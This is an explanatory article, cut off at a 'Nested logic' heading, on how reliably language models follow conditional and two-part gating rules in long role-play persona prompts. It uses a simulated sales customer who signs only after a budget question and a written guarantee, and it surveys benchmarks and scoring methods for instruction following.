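# Do language models follow conditional grading rules and strict gating conditions in long role-play prompts?

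## What is a gating condition, and how can a model get it wrong?

A large language model is a program that writes text by continuing the text it receives, called the prompt. In chat products, the prompt has at least two parts: a system prompt, which contains standing instructions the developer wrote in advance and is normally hidden from the user, and the user's messages. In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected 57,640 different prompts from software on the code-sharing site GitHub. Among the prompts written for a chat interface, which labels each message as system, user or assistant, 64% had two messages, and 96% of those paired a system message with a user message. Researchers call a model's ability to do what its prompt requires "instruction following".

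A persona prompt is a set of standing instructions, usually in the system prompt, that t

ell a model which character to play and by what rules. Giving the model a role is the most common prompting technique in the GitHub collection, making up over 45% of the instances Basmov and colleagues counted. Conditional instructions ("if this happens, do that") make up only 2.9% of the instruction blocks, but prompts average almost seven blocks each, so there is about one conditional instruction for every five prompts. These figures are approximate because a language model labelled the blocks, and it identified the kind of instruction correctly about nine times in ten.

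A gating condition, or gate, is a condition that must hold before a stated outcome may occur. Gates are more demanding than most instructions because the model has to decide, each time, whether the condition holds. A model can obey "answer in French", for example, without working out anything about the situation. *Beyond Instruction Following* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between instructions, which an agent can follow without understanding the background, and rules, which require the agent to judge whether they apply to the case at hand.

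### A customer who signs only if

Suppose a company trains its sales staff with a chatbot that plays a customer. The persona prompt describes her firm, her temper and her usual objections, and sets one strict rule: the customer signs only if the trainee has (a) asked about the budget and (b) offered a written guarantee. This rule is a two-part gate, meaning that it allows an outcome only when both conditions hold.

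The customer should sign if the trainee has both asked about the budget and offered a written guarantee. If the trainee has done only one of these, she should not sign, even if she is pleased about it. If the trainee has done neither, she should refuse, even after a charming pitch. The partial cases need the most attention, because the trainee has done something right and the conversation sounds like progress.

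That is what the company wants, anyway. Whether the prompt requires it depends on a small word. "If" states a sufficient condition: once the trainee has done both things, the signature must follow. "Only if" states a necessary condition: without both things there can be no signature. "If and only if" states both at once. Writing P for "the trainee has done both" and S for "the customer signs", the three rules are P → S, S → P and P ↔ S. They settle different cases:

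| What the trainee has done | "Signs if" | "Signs only if" | "Signs if and only if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about the budget and offered the guarantee | must sign | undecided | must sign |
| Only asked about the budget | undecided | must not sign | must not sign |
| Only offered the guarantee | undecided | must not sign | must not sign |
| Neither | undecided | must not sign | must not sign |

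The first row of the company's rule has a gap: read literally, it allows a customer who has heard the budget question and received the guarantee to keep refusing for another hour.

Designers sometimes leave that hole on purpose. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, built a simulated user who reveals private matters to an emotional-support chatbot only after the chatbot has earned it. They call material behind an open gate "a permission, not an obligation", so some items in a persona's list may never come out. They allow this because they see a character who always talks once the gate opens as just a delayed source of information. A sales trainer might well want a customer who can still refuse a good pitch, but then nobody can mark her refusal as a mistake.

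The "if" wording causes more trouble, because people routinely read more into it than it literally means. The standard example comes from the linguists Geis and Zwicky, who pointed out in 1971 that "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars" invites the hearer to conclude that not mowing the lawn means no money, an inference they called conditional perfection. In *Conditional Strengthening*, von Fintel (2001) thinks they overstated it. The hearer could reasonably ask whether cleaning the garage would also earn the five dollars, and can reliably infer only that the money won't be given unconditionally. Similarly, if an aunt promises a C student five dollars for a B on the next history test, nobody takes her to mean that an A would earn nothing.

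Such cases are common in sales conversations. A trainee who never uses the word "guarantee" but offers a full refund clause in the contract may have done the equivalent of getting an A. Von Fintel does accept the strict reading where a hearer can expect a complete list of conditions, as with a notice that reserves a seat for people who are disabled or over 70. A persona prompt is a bit like that notice, since its author won't be around to add conditions. This is a fair argument for reading its list as complete, but a model may not read it that way.

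Models differ in how they read "if". *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested 313 people and 25 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, on short scenes in Catalan, English, Italian or Spanish. In one scene, Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, the lawn has not been mowed, and the question is whether Paul got the money. Answering "No" takes the perfected reading, in which "if" means "if and only if". Other scenes used sentences such as "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", where the pizza is there whether or not John is hungry. In all four languages, people adjusted their reading to the sentence. Some models kept to the literal truth table and ignored what the speaker evidently meant, and others applied one reading to everything. The scenes have a single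 condition, a few lines of text and no character to play, so they show only that "if" is an unreliable way to word a gate. Experts in logic also find the word ambiguous. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which corrects two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas, the annotators note that "X if P" can express either a sufficient condition or an "if and only if", and they default to the sufficient condition when the context does not help.

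A model may not guess the missing half of the rule. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied underspecification, where a prompt omits an essential requirement and so leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. They left requirements out of prompts and counted one as guessed if the model still satisfied it more than 98% of the time. Models guessed the requirement in 41.1% of cases overall, but in only 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as a warning that a travel adviser should give only when the weather calls for it. The models were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 from 2024 and o3-mini from early 2025, so the percentages are out of date. The gap between them makes sense for any model, because conditional requirements often concern corner cases, which are hard to predict from the rest of a prompt.

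A prompt can settle the undecided cases by stating what the model should do in each. One of the test rules in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) nearly does this. The model must classify a note as "immediate" if and only if both of two code words appear in it, and must disregard the rule if just one appears. These instructions can conflict when one word is missing, because "if and only if" forbids the label, while disregarding the rule sends the model back to the clinical symptoms, which might justify the label on their own. In the longer, safe version of the sales customer's rule, she signs if and only if the trainee has done both, and after one or neither she declines and carries on talking.

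### Two directions of error and two places for it

A model can get a gating condition wrong in two ways. In a false pass, the model grants the outcome although the gate was closed. For example, the trainee has asked about the budget but offered nothing in writing, and the customer says, "You clearly understand our numbers, so where do I sign?" In a false block, the model withholds the outcome although the gate was open, as when the trainee has done both things and the customer says, "It all sounds fine, but I'm not ready to commit."

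The term "false pass" comes from research on tabletop gaming. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models as referees of a horror role-playing game in which risky actions require a dice roll. In the paper, a "False Pass" is a success the referee grants without the required roll, and a "False Check" is a roll the referee demands for a routine action. A false block is broader than a False Check, since a player who rolls needlessly may still succeed.

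In training, the trainee may wrongly learn from a false pass that the guarantee was optional, or from a false block that offering it was useless. A false pass violates the "only if" half of "if and only if", and a false block violates the "if" half. Anyone who wants to count false blocks therefore needs a prompt that includes the "if" half, because a block never violates "only if" alone.

The direction of an error does not show where it arose. RuleBench, a 2024 test of conditional rules by Sun and colleagues, separates two sources. In one part of the test, a model received three rules, only one of which fitted the question, and had to name the rule it would use before reasoning from it. Picking a rule that did not fit was a triggering error, while picking the right rule but drawing the wrong conclusion was an execution error. The models, none newer than GPT-4o, tended to make triggering errors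 when a rule had a long condition, such as a chain of family relations, and execution errors when the condition was easy but the conclusion was deliberately odd. The results are now out of date, but the distinction still applies.

With a single gate, there is no list of rules to choose from, so a trigger error means misjudging whether the rule applies. For example, the trainee says that the firm always stands behind its work, and the customer answers, "Now that I have your guarantee in writing, I'm happy to sign." She has mistaken a vague assurance for condition (b). In an execution error, the model judges the condition correctly but doesn't act accordingly, as when the customer says, "You still haven't offered me a written guarantee, which I do need, but all right, let's sign." Both are false passes. Either kind of error can also cause a false block. A customer who complains that nobody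 has asked what she can afford, ten minutes after the trainee asked, has made a trigger error.

If the customer had only said "let's sign", nobody could have told the two apart. A tester has to assess the judgement separately from the outcome, and how to do that is partly a question of scoring method. Even a reason the model states may not be the one that produced its reply. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) describes the same two steps in the model, which must test whether the condition holds and then route the right answer to the output. More than one internal arrangement could carry out these steps and produce a correct reply.

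### One message, many messages, a fixed order

Gates also differ in how much of a conversation the model must take into account. The simplest depend on a single message. Thavarasa and Sukumar give three patterns of the kind that developers put into working products:

| Condition | If it holds | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The request is for medical advice | refuse | answer |
| The user mentions a refund | send to billing | send to support |
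| The order total exceeds the limit | flag the order | approve it |

All three specify what to do in both cases, but they are not equally easy to judge. It is easy to check whether an order total is above the limit. It is harder to classify a user who writes "I don't want a refund, I want it to work", who has mentioned a refund but probably belongs with support. The dice-roll decision in the *Call of Cthulhu* test also concerns a single message. The referee model receives a description of the scene and one statement from the player, and is instructed to require a roll "if and only if" the scene implies meaningful risk or difficulty.

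The sales gate is harder because its conditions accumulate over several messages. The budget question may come in the third message and the guarantee in the fifteenth, and neither opens the gate alone. Simulated patients for training therapists often work like this. In *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026), a patient named Sam sticks to neutral topics, such as stress at work, until a cumulative score for the session passes a threshold. In *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios*, Mohta, Sethi and colleagues (2026) make a hidden fact available only when both a specific condition holds and the patient's trust has reached a set level. Trust rises when the clinician is considerate, stays the same when they are neutral and falls when they are dismissive.

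That last detail separates their gate from the customer's. Once the trainee has asked about the budget, the question stays asked. Trust can drain away again, so it isn't enough for the model to remember that the patient trusted the clinician at some earlier point. (In both systems the software keeps locked facts away from the model that writes the patient's lines, which spares it much of the work of guarding them.)

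Other gates require events to happen in a particular order. The simulated user of Liu and colleagues has a ladder of five gates, and each step asks for more than the one before:

- The first is open from the start.
- The second needs a relevant open question, or a topic that continues naturally.
- The third needs one accurate reflection of what the user feels, without judgement and without advice that talks over the feeling.
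- The fourth needs the chatbot to keep that up for at least two consecutive exchanges.
- The fifth needs it, in addition, to have responded steadily to a fairly intimate disclosure, without avoiding it or lecturing.

The chatbot cannot skip from the third step to the fifth, and it drops back a step if it judges or lectures the user. One persona is a woman whose parents keep pressing her to meet marriage prospects. She complains about this freely, but she doesn't admit that she wants someone until she feels heard. Before then, she laughs the subject off. Her fear of ending up alone is behind the last gate, and she may never voice it.

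Prompt writers can easily forget to specify the order of conditions. In logic, "a and b" is the same as "b and a", so if a customer is supposed to sign once the trainee has asked about the budget and offered a guarantee, the customer should sign even if the trainee opens with the guarantee and asks about the budget at the end. But a sales trainer may think that a guarantee offered before anyone has discussed money is a reflex and should not count. A trainer who wants the conditions met in sequence has to include the word "then" in the prompt.

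### The ingredients of the full problem

The sales exercise combines five things that researchers mostly study separately: a condition, a conjunction of conditions, a persona, a long prompt and a long conversation. The model has to judge whether a condition is met before it acts, and the conjunction adds cases in which only one of the two requirements is met. The persona adds motives of its own. A customer described in the prompt as friendly and short of time has good reason, in character, to sign early, and the model has to portray those traits without letting them decide the outcome.

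Long prompts and long conversations both make the rule harder to follow. Yang and colleagues note that commercial prompts can run to thousands of words, so the one sentence about signing may sit among pages about the customer's firm and manner of speaking. By the time the trainee offers a guarantee, the budget question may be forty messages back, or the trainee may only have said "I'm sure we can find a price that works for you", which sounds like asking about the budget but doesn't actually ask about it.

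## How is obedience to a conditional rule measured?

Most tests of instruction following break a prompt into separate requirements and check the model's reply against each one. For the sales customer, the list might include staying in character, keeping replies under 80 words, never naming a competitor and signing only when the gate is open. The same checks yield two different scores:

- constraint-level pass rate = requirements met ÷ requirements set, over all tasks
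- task-level pass rate = tasks with every requirement met ÷ all tasks

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports both the share of single requirements met and the share of prompts followed in full. Its prompts come from 50 working AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, met 58.5% of the requirements but followed only 26.4% of the prompts in full. In *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a checker gives each requirement a 1 or a 0, and the task score is the product of these values, so a task scores 1 only if every requirement is met.

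The two scores differ because a model must meet every requirement to complete a task. If it meets each requirement with probability p, and its misses are independent, it completes a task with k requirements with probability p^k. At p = 0.9, that is 90% for one requirement, 48% for seven and 17% for seventeen. Real results look similar. Half of Xu and colleagues' test used requirements about meaning, such as tone or persona, with an average of 6.8 per task. Their 14 models met 90.6% of the individual requirements but passed only 53.0% to 76.5% of the tasks, depending on the model.

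Neither score alone is much use for measuring whether a model obeys a gate. Suppose the persona prompt sets 20 requirements, and the customer meets 19 of them but signs for everyone. In a scene where she should have refused, her constraint-level pass rate is still 95%. Her task-level pass rate is zero, but it would also be zero if she had refused correctly and gone one word over an 80-word limit. A tester who cares about the gate has to score it separately.

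### Programs and judges

A program can check some requirements exactly, such as a word count or the presence of a keyword, and it returns the same result every time. It can't tell whether a reply sounds like a tired purchasing manager, so researchers use an LLM judge for that, a language model that reads the reply and decides whether it meets the requirement. Some checks need both. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a rule requires an abstract to have at least 100 words, so a language model first finds the abstract in the reply and a program then counts its words.

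To check whether a model obeyed a gate, a tester must know whether the gate's condition was met and whether the model granted the outcome. The tester can settle the first in advance by writing the whole conversation up to the decisive reply, including everything the trainee says. A program can check the second if the model, playing the customer, has to end each reply with "Signed" or "Not signed". Exercises with live trainees are harder to score because someone has to decide whether a vague assurance counted as a written guarantee. The model had to make the same judgement, and if it got it wrong, an LLM judge may well do so for the same reason.

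The choice of judge can change a model's score by several points, but it barely affects how the models rank. Xu and colleagues had three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, mark the same saved replies from 14 models. Changing the judge moved a model's task-level pass rate by 5.0 to 8.7 points. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's replies scored 82.0% when it judged them itself and 73.3% when GPT-5.5 did. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient judge for 12 of the 14 models, so this isn't clear evidence that it favours its own replies. The correlation between any two judges' rankings was at least 0.97, where 1 means an identical order.

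A stable ranking is enough for choosing between models. But a sales trainer who has already chosen one wants to know how often the customer it plays will sign when she shouldn't, and that absolute rate depends on the judge.

Verdicts on single requirements are also shakier than the ranking. Any two of the judges agreed on 93% to 95% of the requirements they marked. But about 90% of requirements passed under any judge, so two judges would have agreed on roughly 85% by chance alone. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

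kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The three pairs of judges scored between 0.53 and 0.64, which Xu and colleagues call moderate. They think the disagreements average out over thousands of requirements, which would explain the steady ranking. But a gate test may have only a hundred verdicts, and the errors it is meant to detect may be rare. If a customer wrongly signs in 3 of 75 scenes, and the judge misreads one scene in 20, the judge will report about as many false passes that didn't happen as ones that did.

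Adding judges has limited benefit. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), which tested judges on research and coding tasks, found that majority voting brought consistent but diminishing gains. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three LLM judges was less accurate than the best comparable single judge on every set of tasks, by up to 14.7 points. These results are compatible because voting cancels out mistakes that judges make independently, but not mistakes they share.

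### Rules whose condition did not hold

Scoring a conditional rule requires deciding how to treat cases where its condition was not met. Qi and colleagues split each conditional rule into a yes/no question and a plain requirement. For example, a rule that any output over 100 words must include the keyword "paper" becomes the question of whether the output has more than 100 words, and the requirement to include the keyword. Scoring starts with the question, and if the answer is no, the rule is excluded from the score.

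Scoring a rule only when its condition is met makes sense for the keyword rule, since a short reply that happens to contain "paper" does nothing wrong. It doesn't work for a gate such as "if the trainee has done both things, the customer signs". A model that signs for everybody obeys this rule every time it applies, and the scenes in which it signs wrongly are never scored. The method therefore detects when a model fails to apply a rule, but not when it applies the rule wrongly. A tester can fix this by adding a second rule, "if the trainee has not done both, the customer declines", so that one of the two applies in every scene.

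Qi and colleagues also used the split to separate trigger errors from execution errors. They took conditional rules that four models from 2024 and early 2025 had broken, deleted the condition, and ran the prompt again with only the bare requirement. If the model now obeyed, they concluded that it had misjudged the condition. If it still failed, they attributed the failure to the requirement itself. More than 30% of the failures were trigger errors. The method is useful but imperfect, because deleting the condition also makes the instruction shorter and plainer, which may itself help. It also covers only rules that should have applied, so it cannot explain a false pass in which the customer signs too early.

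### A hundred scenes

Suppose a tester writes 100 scenes for the sales customer, 25 for each of the four cases: the trainee has done both things, only asked about the budget, only offered the guarantee, or done neither. The gate is therefore open in 25 scenes and closed in 75. Here is how some simple ways of behaving would score:

| How the customer behaves | Correct scenes (of 100) | False passes (of 75) | False blocks (of 25) |
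|---|---|---|---|
| Always signs | 25 | 75 | 0 |
| Always refuses | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| Signs if the trainee asked about the budget | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Signs if the trainee did either thing | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Follows the rule | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A customer who always refuses scores 75% while ignoring the conversation. A customer who ignores the guarantee and signs for anyone who asks about the budget also scores 75%, but all her errors are signing when she should refuse, rather than refusing when she should sign.

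The tester's choice of scenes also affects the result:

accuracy = share of open scenes × (1 − false block rate) + share of closed scenes × (1 − false pass rate)

With 50 open and 50 closed scenes, a model that always signs and a model that always refuses would both score 50%. Averaging the two halves of the formula with equal weight has the same effect for any mix of scenes, and the result is called balanced accuracy. This is an improvement, but it doesn't show whether the errors are false passes or false blocks. Testers should report the two separately, as Chen and colleagues did with the False Passes and False Checks of their game referees.

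Breaking the false passes down by case also helps distinguish a consistent error from occasional carelessness. The customer who ignores the guarantee has a false pass rate of 33% because she is wrong in all 25 scenes where the trainee only asked about the budget, and right everywhere else.

### Changing one fact

Separate error rates can still mislead if the open and closed scenes differ in other ways. For example, the trainees who offer a guarantee may also be more polite, and the model might be signing because of the politeness. A paired test rules this out by using two versions of one scene that differ only in whether the condition holds.

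*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a question that spread on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommended walking, although the car has to be there. An answer of "drive" may reflect that requirement, or just a general bias towards driving. One way to check is to ask about going to the same car wash to buy a gift card, which doesn't require the car. If the answer is still "drive", the first answer probably didn't depend on where the car needed to be.

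The researchers built 100 such pairs. In each, one option respects a practical constraint and the other is easier but ignores it. A small edit removes the constraint, for example by turning a couch into a lamp, which a person can carry. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if the option preferred by at least four of the five switched after the edit. In July 2026, ten models answered each version seven times, choosing A or B so that a program could read the answer.

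Calling the option that respects the constraint "cautious", the main score is:

selectivity = P(cautious option | constraint present) − P(cautious option | constraint removed)

A perfect model scores 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always picks the cautious option scores 1 − 1 = 0, even though it gets every constraint-present question right. The human raters scored 0.87, which is somewhat inflated because their ratings decided which pairs stayed in the test.

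Li and colleagues also sorted the pairs by each model's most common answer to each version. "Over-applied" means that the model chose the cautious option in both versions, and "under-applied" that it chose the easy option in both:

| Model | Selective | Over-applied | Under-applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81 | 19 | 0 |
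| GPT-OSS-120B | 66 | 19 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 29 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 41 | 39 | 19 |

(GPT-OSS-120B had one pair without a clear answer, and Llama 4 Scout got one pair exactly the wrong way round.)

Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly every time the constraint was present, so a test with only those scenes would have given it full marks and first place. It came fourth when the test also included versions with the constraint removed. All ten models over-applied constraints more often than they missed them.

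If the easy option is the outcome behind the gate, over-applying a constraint is roughly a false block and under-applying one is roughly a false pass. The constraints in this test are mostly unstated, so the model has to infer, for example, that nobody can carry a couch home. A written gate states the condition, so these results don't show that role-play customers mostly err by refusing. When Li and colleagues added a clause stating the constraint, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the constraint-present scenes rose from 92% to 97%. The scenes also lack a persona, a two-part condition and a long conversation, so only the method carries over to the sales exercise.

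They also ran a finer version of the test on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They measured how strongly each model leaned towards "walk" or "drive" at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for washing the car and for getting a coffee. If the need to bring the car worked as a gate, distance would not affect the leaning in the car-wash case. It did in all seven models, and the car-wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve, but shifted towards driving. The need for the car acted as one more consideration to weigh against distance. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer at every distance, but only because it leaned so weakly towards walking in the first place.

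A sales trainer could apply this idea by leaving out the guarantee and making the pitch more and more charming. If the customer treats the rule as a gate, charm should have no effect. If she becomes steadily more likely to sign as the charm increases, she is treating the missing guarantee as a weakness that a good enough pitch will outweigh.

Paired scenes also expose false improvements. When Li and colleagues told DeepSeek R1 to first imagine that the most obvious resource in the scene was missing, its accuracy on scenes with the constraint hardly changed. But on the versions with the constraint removed, it chose the cautious option 31 percentage points more often. Testing only the scenes with the constraint would have made the instruction seem harmless.

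LLM judges can go wrong in a similar way. GPT-5.4 marked 480 of the answers twice. It agreed with the program every time when it saw only the question, the correct answer and the model's reply. With a description of the scenario's constraint added, it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to constraint-removed scenes as wrong. A judge for the sales exercise could make the same mistake if its instructions emphasize the missing guarantee but the trainee has offered one. It is safer to give the judge the correct outcome for each scene.

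Testing a two-part gate takes three versions of each scene. Both conditions are met in one version, and a different condition is missing in each of the other two. To remove a written guarantee, for example, the tester might change "I'll put that guarantee in writing" to "I'll give you my word on that guarantee" and leave everything else the same. The customer passes if she signs in the full version and declines in the other two. Deciding each version by coin toss would produce a pass one time in eight.

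### Why one run is not enough

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same scene can end differently on a second run. Small samples also leave error rates uncertain. A customer who makes no mistakes in 25 open scenes could still have a false block rate of up to about 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Real trainees will also word things differently from the tester.

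*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this last problem with 541 short prompts that carry rules about format, such as a minimum number of words. Each prompt has nine variants: three reword it, three add a harmless extra requirement, and three change a detail, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". The paper's measure, reliable@k, is the share of prompts for which the model succeeds on all k versions. GPT-5, from 2025, succeeded on 95.9% of the original prompts, but its reliable@10 was 78.4%.

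Rewording alone accounts for a smaller drop. GPT-5 got the original and all three rewordings right for 90.4% of the prompts. When three variants with extra requirements replaced the rewordings, it got all four right for 86.5%.

To see how much of the problem is plain randomness, Dong and colleagues also ran the original prompts ten times each on four models. Two of these are typical:

| Model | Original prompt, one run | Original prompt, all ten runs correct | Ten versions, all correct |
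|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |

Repeating the identical prompt therefore reveals only part of the unreliability. These prompts are single messages with unconditional rules, so the size of the drop may differ for a gate. Of the few personas tested in the system prompt, some lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%, but the one that lowered Qwen3-8B's score most had little or no effect on Llama-3.3-70B.

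Repeating a scene can't replace the paired test either. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 95% of the prompts correctly in at least five of seven runs, and the same 95% correctly in all seven. Its mistakes were mostly stable, so rerunning a scene would have repeated the wrong answer and made it look dependable. For the sales customer, a tester could write each of the three versions of a scene in five different wordings and run each wording five times. The resulting 75 replies per scene would cost little to generate, though reading them would be tedious.

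## How much harder are conditional and combined rules?

In a 2025 study by Qi and colleagues, models followed conditional requirements much less often than plain ones. The study used 707 agent prompts, averaging 1,723 words and about 12 requirements each, and sorted the requirements by how the prompt expressed them. GPT-4o, from 2024, met 58.0% of the plain requirements and 35.1% of the conditional ones. DeepSeek-V3 did best of the 15 models on conditional requirements, meeting 41.5%.

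Trigger errors seem to explain most of this gap. If they caused 30% of GPT-4o's failures, roughly the share mentioned earlier, removing the conditions would have raised its score from 35% to about 55%, close to its 58% on plain requirements. In the remaining failures, the model did not meet the requirement itself. For example, a model that struggles to write a valid table will also struggle when told to write one "if the user asks for figures".

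Some of these conditions differ from a gate because they concern the model's own reply. The rule about a keyword in outputs over 100 words, for instance, requires the model to anticipate how long its answer will be, whereas the sales customer only has to look back at what the trainee has already said. The scores also leave out every rule whose condition did not hold, so the 35.1% does not measure false passes.

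Models followed longer prompts less well, and above 6,000 words the share that any model followed in full was close to zero. Qi and colleagues advise splitting such tasks into several shorter prompts. However, long prompts usually contain more requirements, so a perfect reply is less likely even if length itself does no harm. A sales trainer with a 6,000-word persona prompt can expect the simulated customer to break some rule in almost every conversation, though not necessarily the rule about signing.

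About a quarter of the prompts also contained rules about other rules, such as which of two requirements takes priority. Models did worst when such a rule meant following only one particular requirement. Persona prompts often need a similar rule, such as "she is friendly and eager to please, but the signing rule comes first".

### Conditional rules in newer models

Conditional rules are no longer especially hard for models from 2026, at least in programming work. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as coding agents, which edit files, run commands and report back to a user. Each of the 60 jobs came with 25 to 35 rules, spread across places such as the system prompt, project files and user messages. Under one kind of conditional rule, the agent must run a validation step whenever a configuration changes.

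The models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, followed 80.9% of the rules in the conditional-logic family, with individual models ranging from 78.1% to 88.2%. When the researchers instead grouped the rules by logical form, the models followed 79.7% of conditional rules, 79.4% of numerical limits and 76.0% of outright commands and prohibitions.

These figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 35.1%, because the tasks and rules differ and an LLM judge helped decide about 87% of the verdicts. Comparing the gaps within each test is safer. GPT-4o scored 23 points lower on conditional requirements than on plain ones, while the newer models scored almost 4 points higher on conditional rules than on commands. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Huang and colleagues did not rerun the failed rules without their conditions. The conditional rules may have required easier things.

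Their scores also exclude rules that never became relevant during a job, so the 80.9% again covers only cases where the agent should have acted. There is some indirect evidence about cases where it should have held back. Agents did too much, breaking a prohibition or an upper limit, 20.8% of the time, and did too little, breaking a requirement to act or to meet a minimum, 23.8% of the time. These rates are close, so the models had no strong general tendency toward either error. The prohibitions were unconditional, though, and one that lapses halfway through a conversation might be harder to follow.

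A model can also follow a rule by accident, because it would have done the same thing without it. To find out what models do by default, Huang and colleagues ran tasks on nine models without the rule, covering 287 rules. All 12 models in the main test scored lower on rules that oppose the default than on rules in general, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points.

If the model playing the sales customer tends to accept any decent pitch, refusing one that lacks a guarantee goes against that tendency, while signing after a complete pitch does not. A trainer can check for the tendency by deleting the signing rule from the persona prompt and rerunning the same scenes. If the customer still refuses the incomplete pitches, her refusals in the original test were weak evidence that she was following the rule.

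### Conditions that steer a procedure

In the coding test, each conditional rule triggers a single action, but conditions can also decide which path a whole procedure takes. *CCR-Bench* (Xue, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes 70 tasks of this kind, such as booking flights, handling customer service and helping someone with a printer. The model has to hold a conversation, call software tools and take different branches depending on what happens. Certain phrases from the user start a smaller procedure inside the main one, without notice in the instructions, and the model then has to return to where it left off.

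A task counts as a success only if the model carries it out exactly as specified. Seven of the eight models date from 2025 and one from 2024. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 70.0% of the tasks, and GPT-4.1 completed 52.9%. Both got most individual steps right (84.4% and 80.0%), so a typical failed task still had most of its steps right. All the models did worse on the 19 everyday tasks with a hidden detour than on the 36 without one.

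A task fails if the model takes a branch it should have skipped or skips one it should have taken. In that respect, the success rate measures gating better than the scores above, which cover only one of these errors. But it doesn't separate misjudged conditions from other mistakes, such as calling a tool with the wrong date, and it is based on only 55 everyday tasks.

### Several requirements at once

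The sales gate has two conditions, so it is natural to look at how models cope with several requirements together. Xu and colleagues provide the most detailed recent evidence. The semantic half of their test, with its requirements about tone and persona, came up earlier. The other half consists of 1,245 tasks with format requirements that a program can check, such as placing a keyword at an exact position in the text. They built each task in four steps:

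- A language model strips a real user's request down to its topic.
- A second model plays the user and develops the topic into a conversation with four to ten user messages.
- One to three requirements go into different messages, the first of them always into the opening one.
- A strong model attempts the final reply up to eight times, and the task survives only if at least one attempt satisfies every requirement.

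The model reads the finished conversation and writes only the last reply, which must satisfy every request the user has made so far. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in 2026, satisfying every requirement in 48.4% of the tasks. The average over 14 models was 25.1%.

Most of the models' success rates fell by about two-thirds when the number of requirements rose from one to three. On average, the models passed 33.4% of tasks with one requirement, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Stronger models started higher but mostly lost the same proportion, though the two Gemini models lost only about half. The share of individual requirements that models met stayed between 33% and 40%. Success rates therefore seem to fall because each extra requirement is another one the model can fail, not because it makes the others harder to meet.

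The decline would be steeper, however, if misses were independent. A model that meets each requirement a third of the time would then pass about 11% of tasks with two requirements and 4% of those with three. The actual pass rates are much higher, so successes must cluster on the same tasks. Some topics probably leave more room for odd formatting than others, and the filter discards combinations that even a strong model could not manage. GPT-4o's results on the agent prompts also suggest clustering. It met 58.5% of individual requirements. If its misses were independent, it would almost never satisfy every requirement in a prompt with a dozen of them, yet it fully followed 26.4% of the prompts.

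Requirements about meaning are easier to meet individually, but models also fail more often when a task has many of them. Models passed 75.7% of tasks with one to three such requirements and 28.3% of those with 15 to 20. A detailed persona prompt can easily contain 15 to 20.

Conversation length made no detectable difference between four and ten user messages, and models met requirements from the opening message as often as those from the latest one, so forgetting probably doesn't explain the failures. This may not hold for longer conversations. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy falls by more than 11% from the first message of a conversation to the last when there is one requirement, and by more than 38% when there are several.

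Models did considerably better when they wrote out intermediate steps, often called thinking, before answering. Turning thinking on raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6% and the smaller Qwen3.5 9B from 16.0% to 28.0%. Without thinking, going from the 4B version to the 27B version, which is nearly seven times larger, added only about 7 points. Thinking probably helps because a model that drafts first can check its draft against the list. But it also lengthened replies from about 700 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to between 5,300 and 6,100, and a trainee who has just made an offer may not want to wait that long for the customer to answer.

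All of these are requirements on the model's output, so a task with two of them requires a text with two properties. A two-part gate instead requires the model to judge whether two things have happened in the conversation, and the reply can be as simple as "yes, let's sign". A model could therefore be very bad at placing keywords and still notice that nobody has offered a guarantee, or it could write a good 80-word reply in character that closes a deal the rule forbids.

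Adding a requirement on the output can only lower the chance of success, while adding a condition to a gate makes a wrong signature less likely and a wrong refusal more likely. The effect of an extra gate condition on the error rate therefore depends on the scene, so a drop from 33% to 12% on three formatting requirements can't be used to estimate how a model will do on a gate with three conditions.

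### Nested logic

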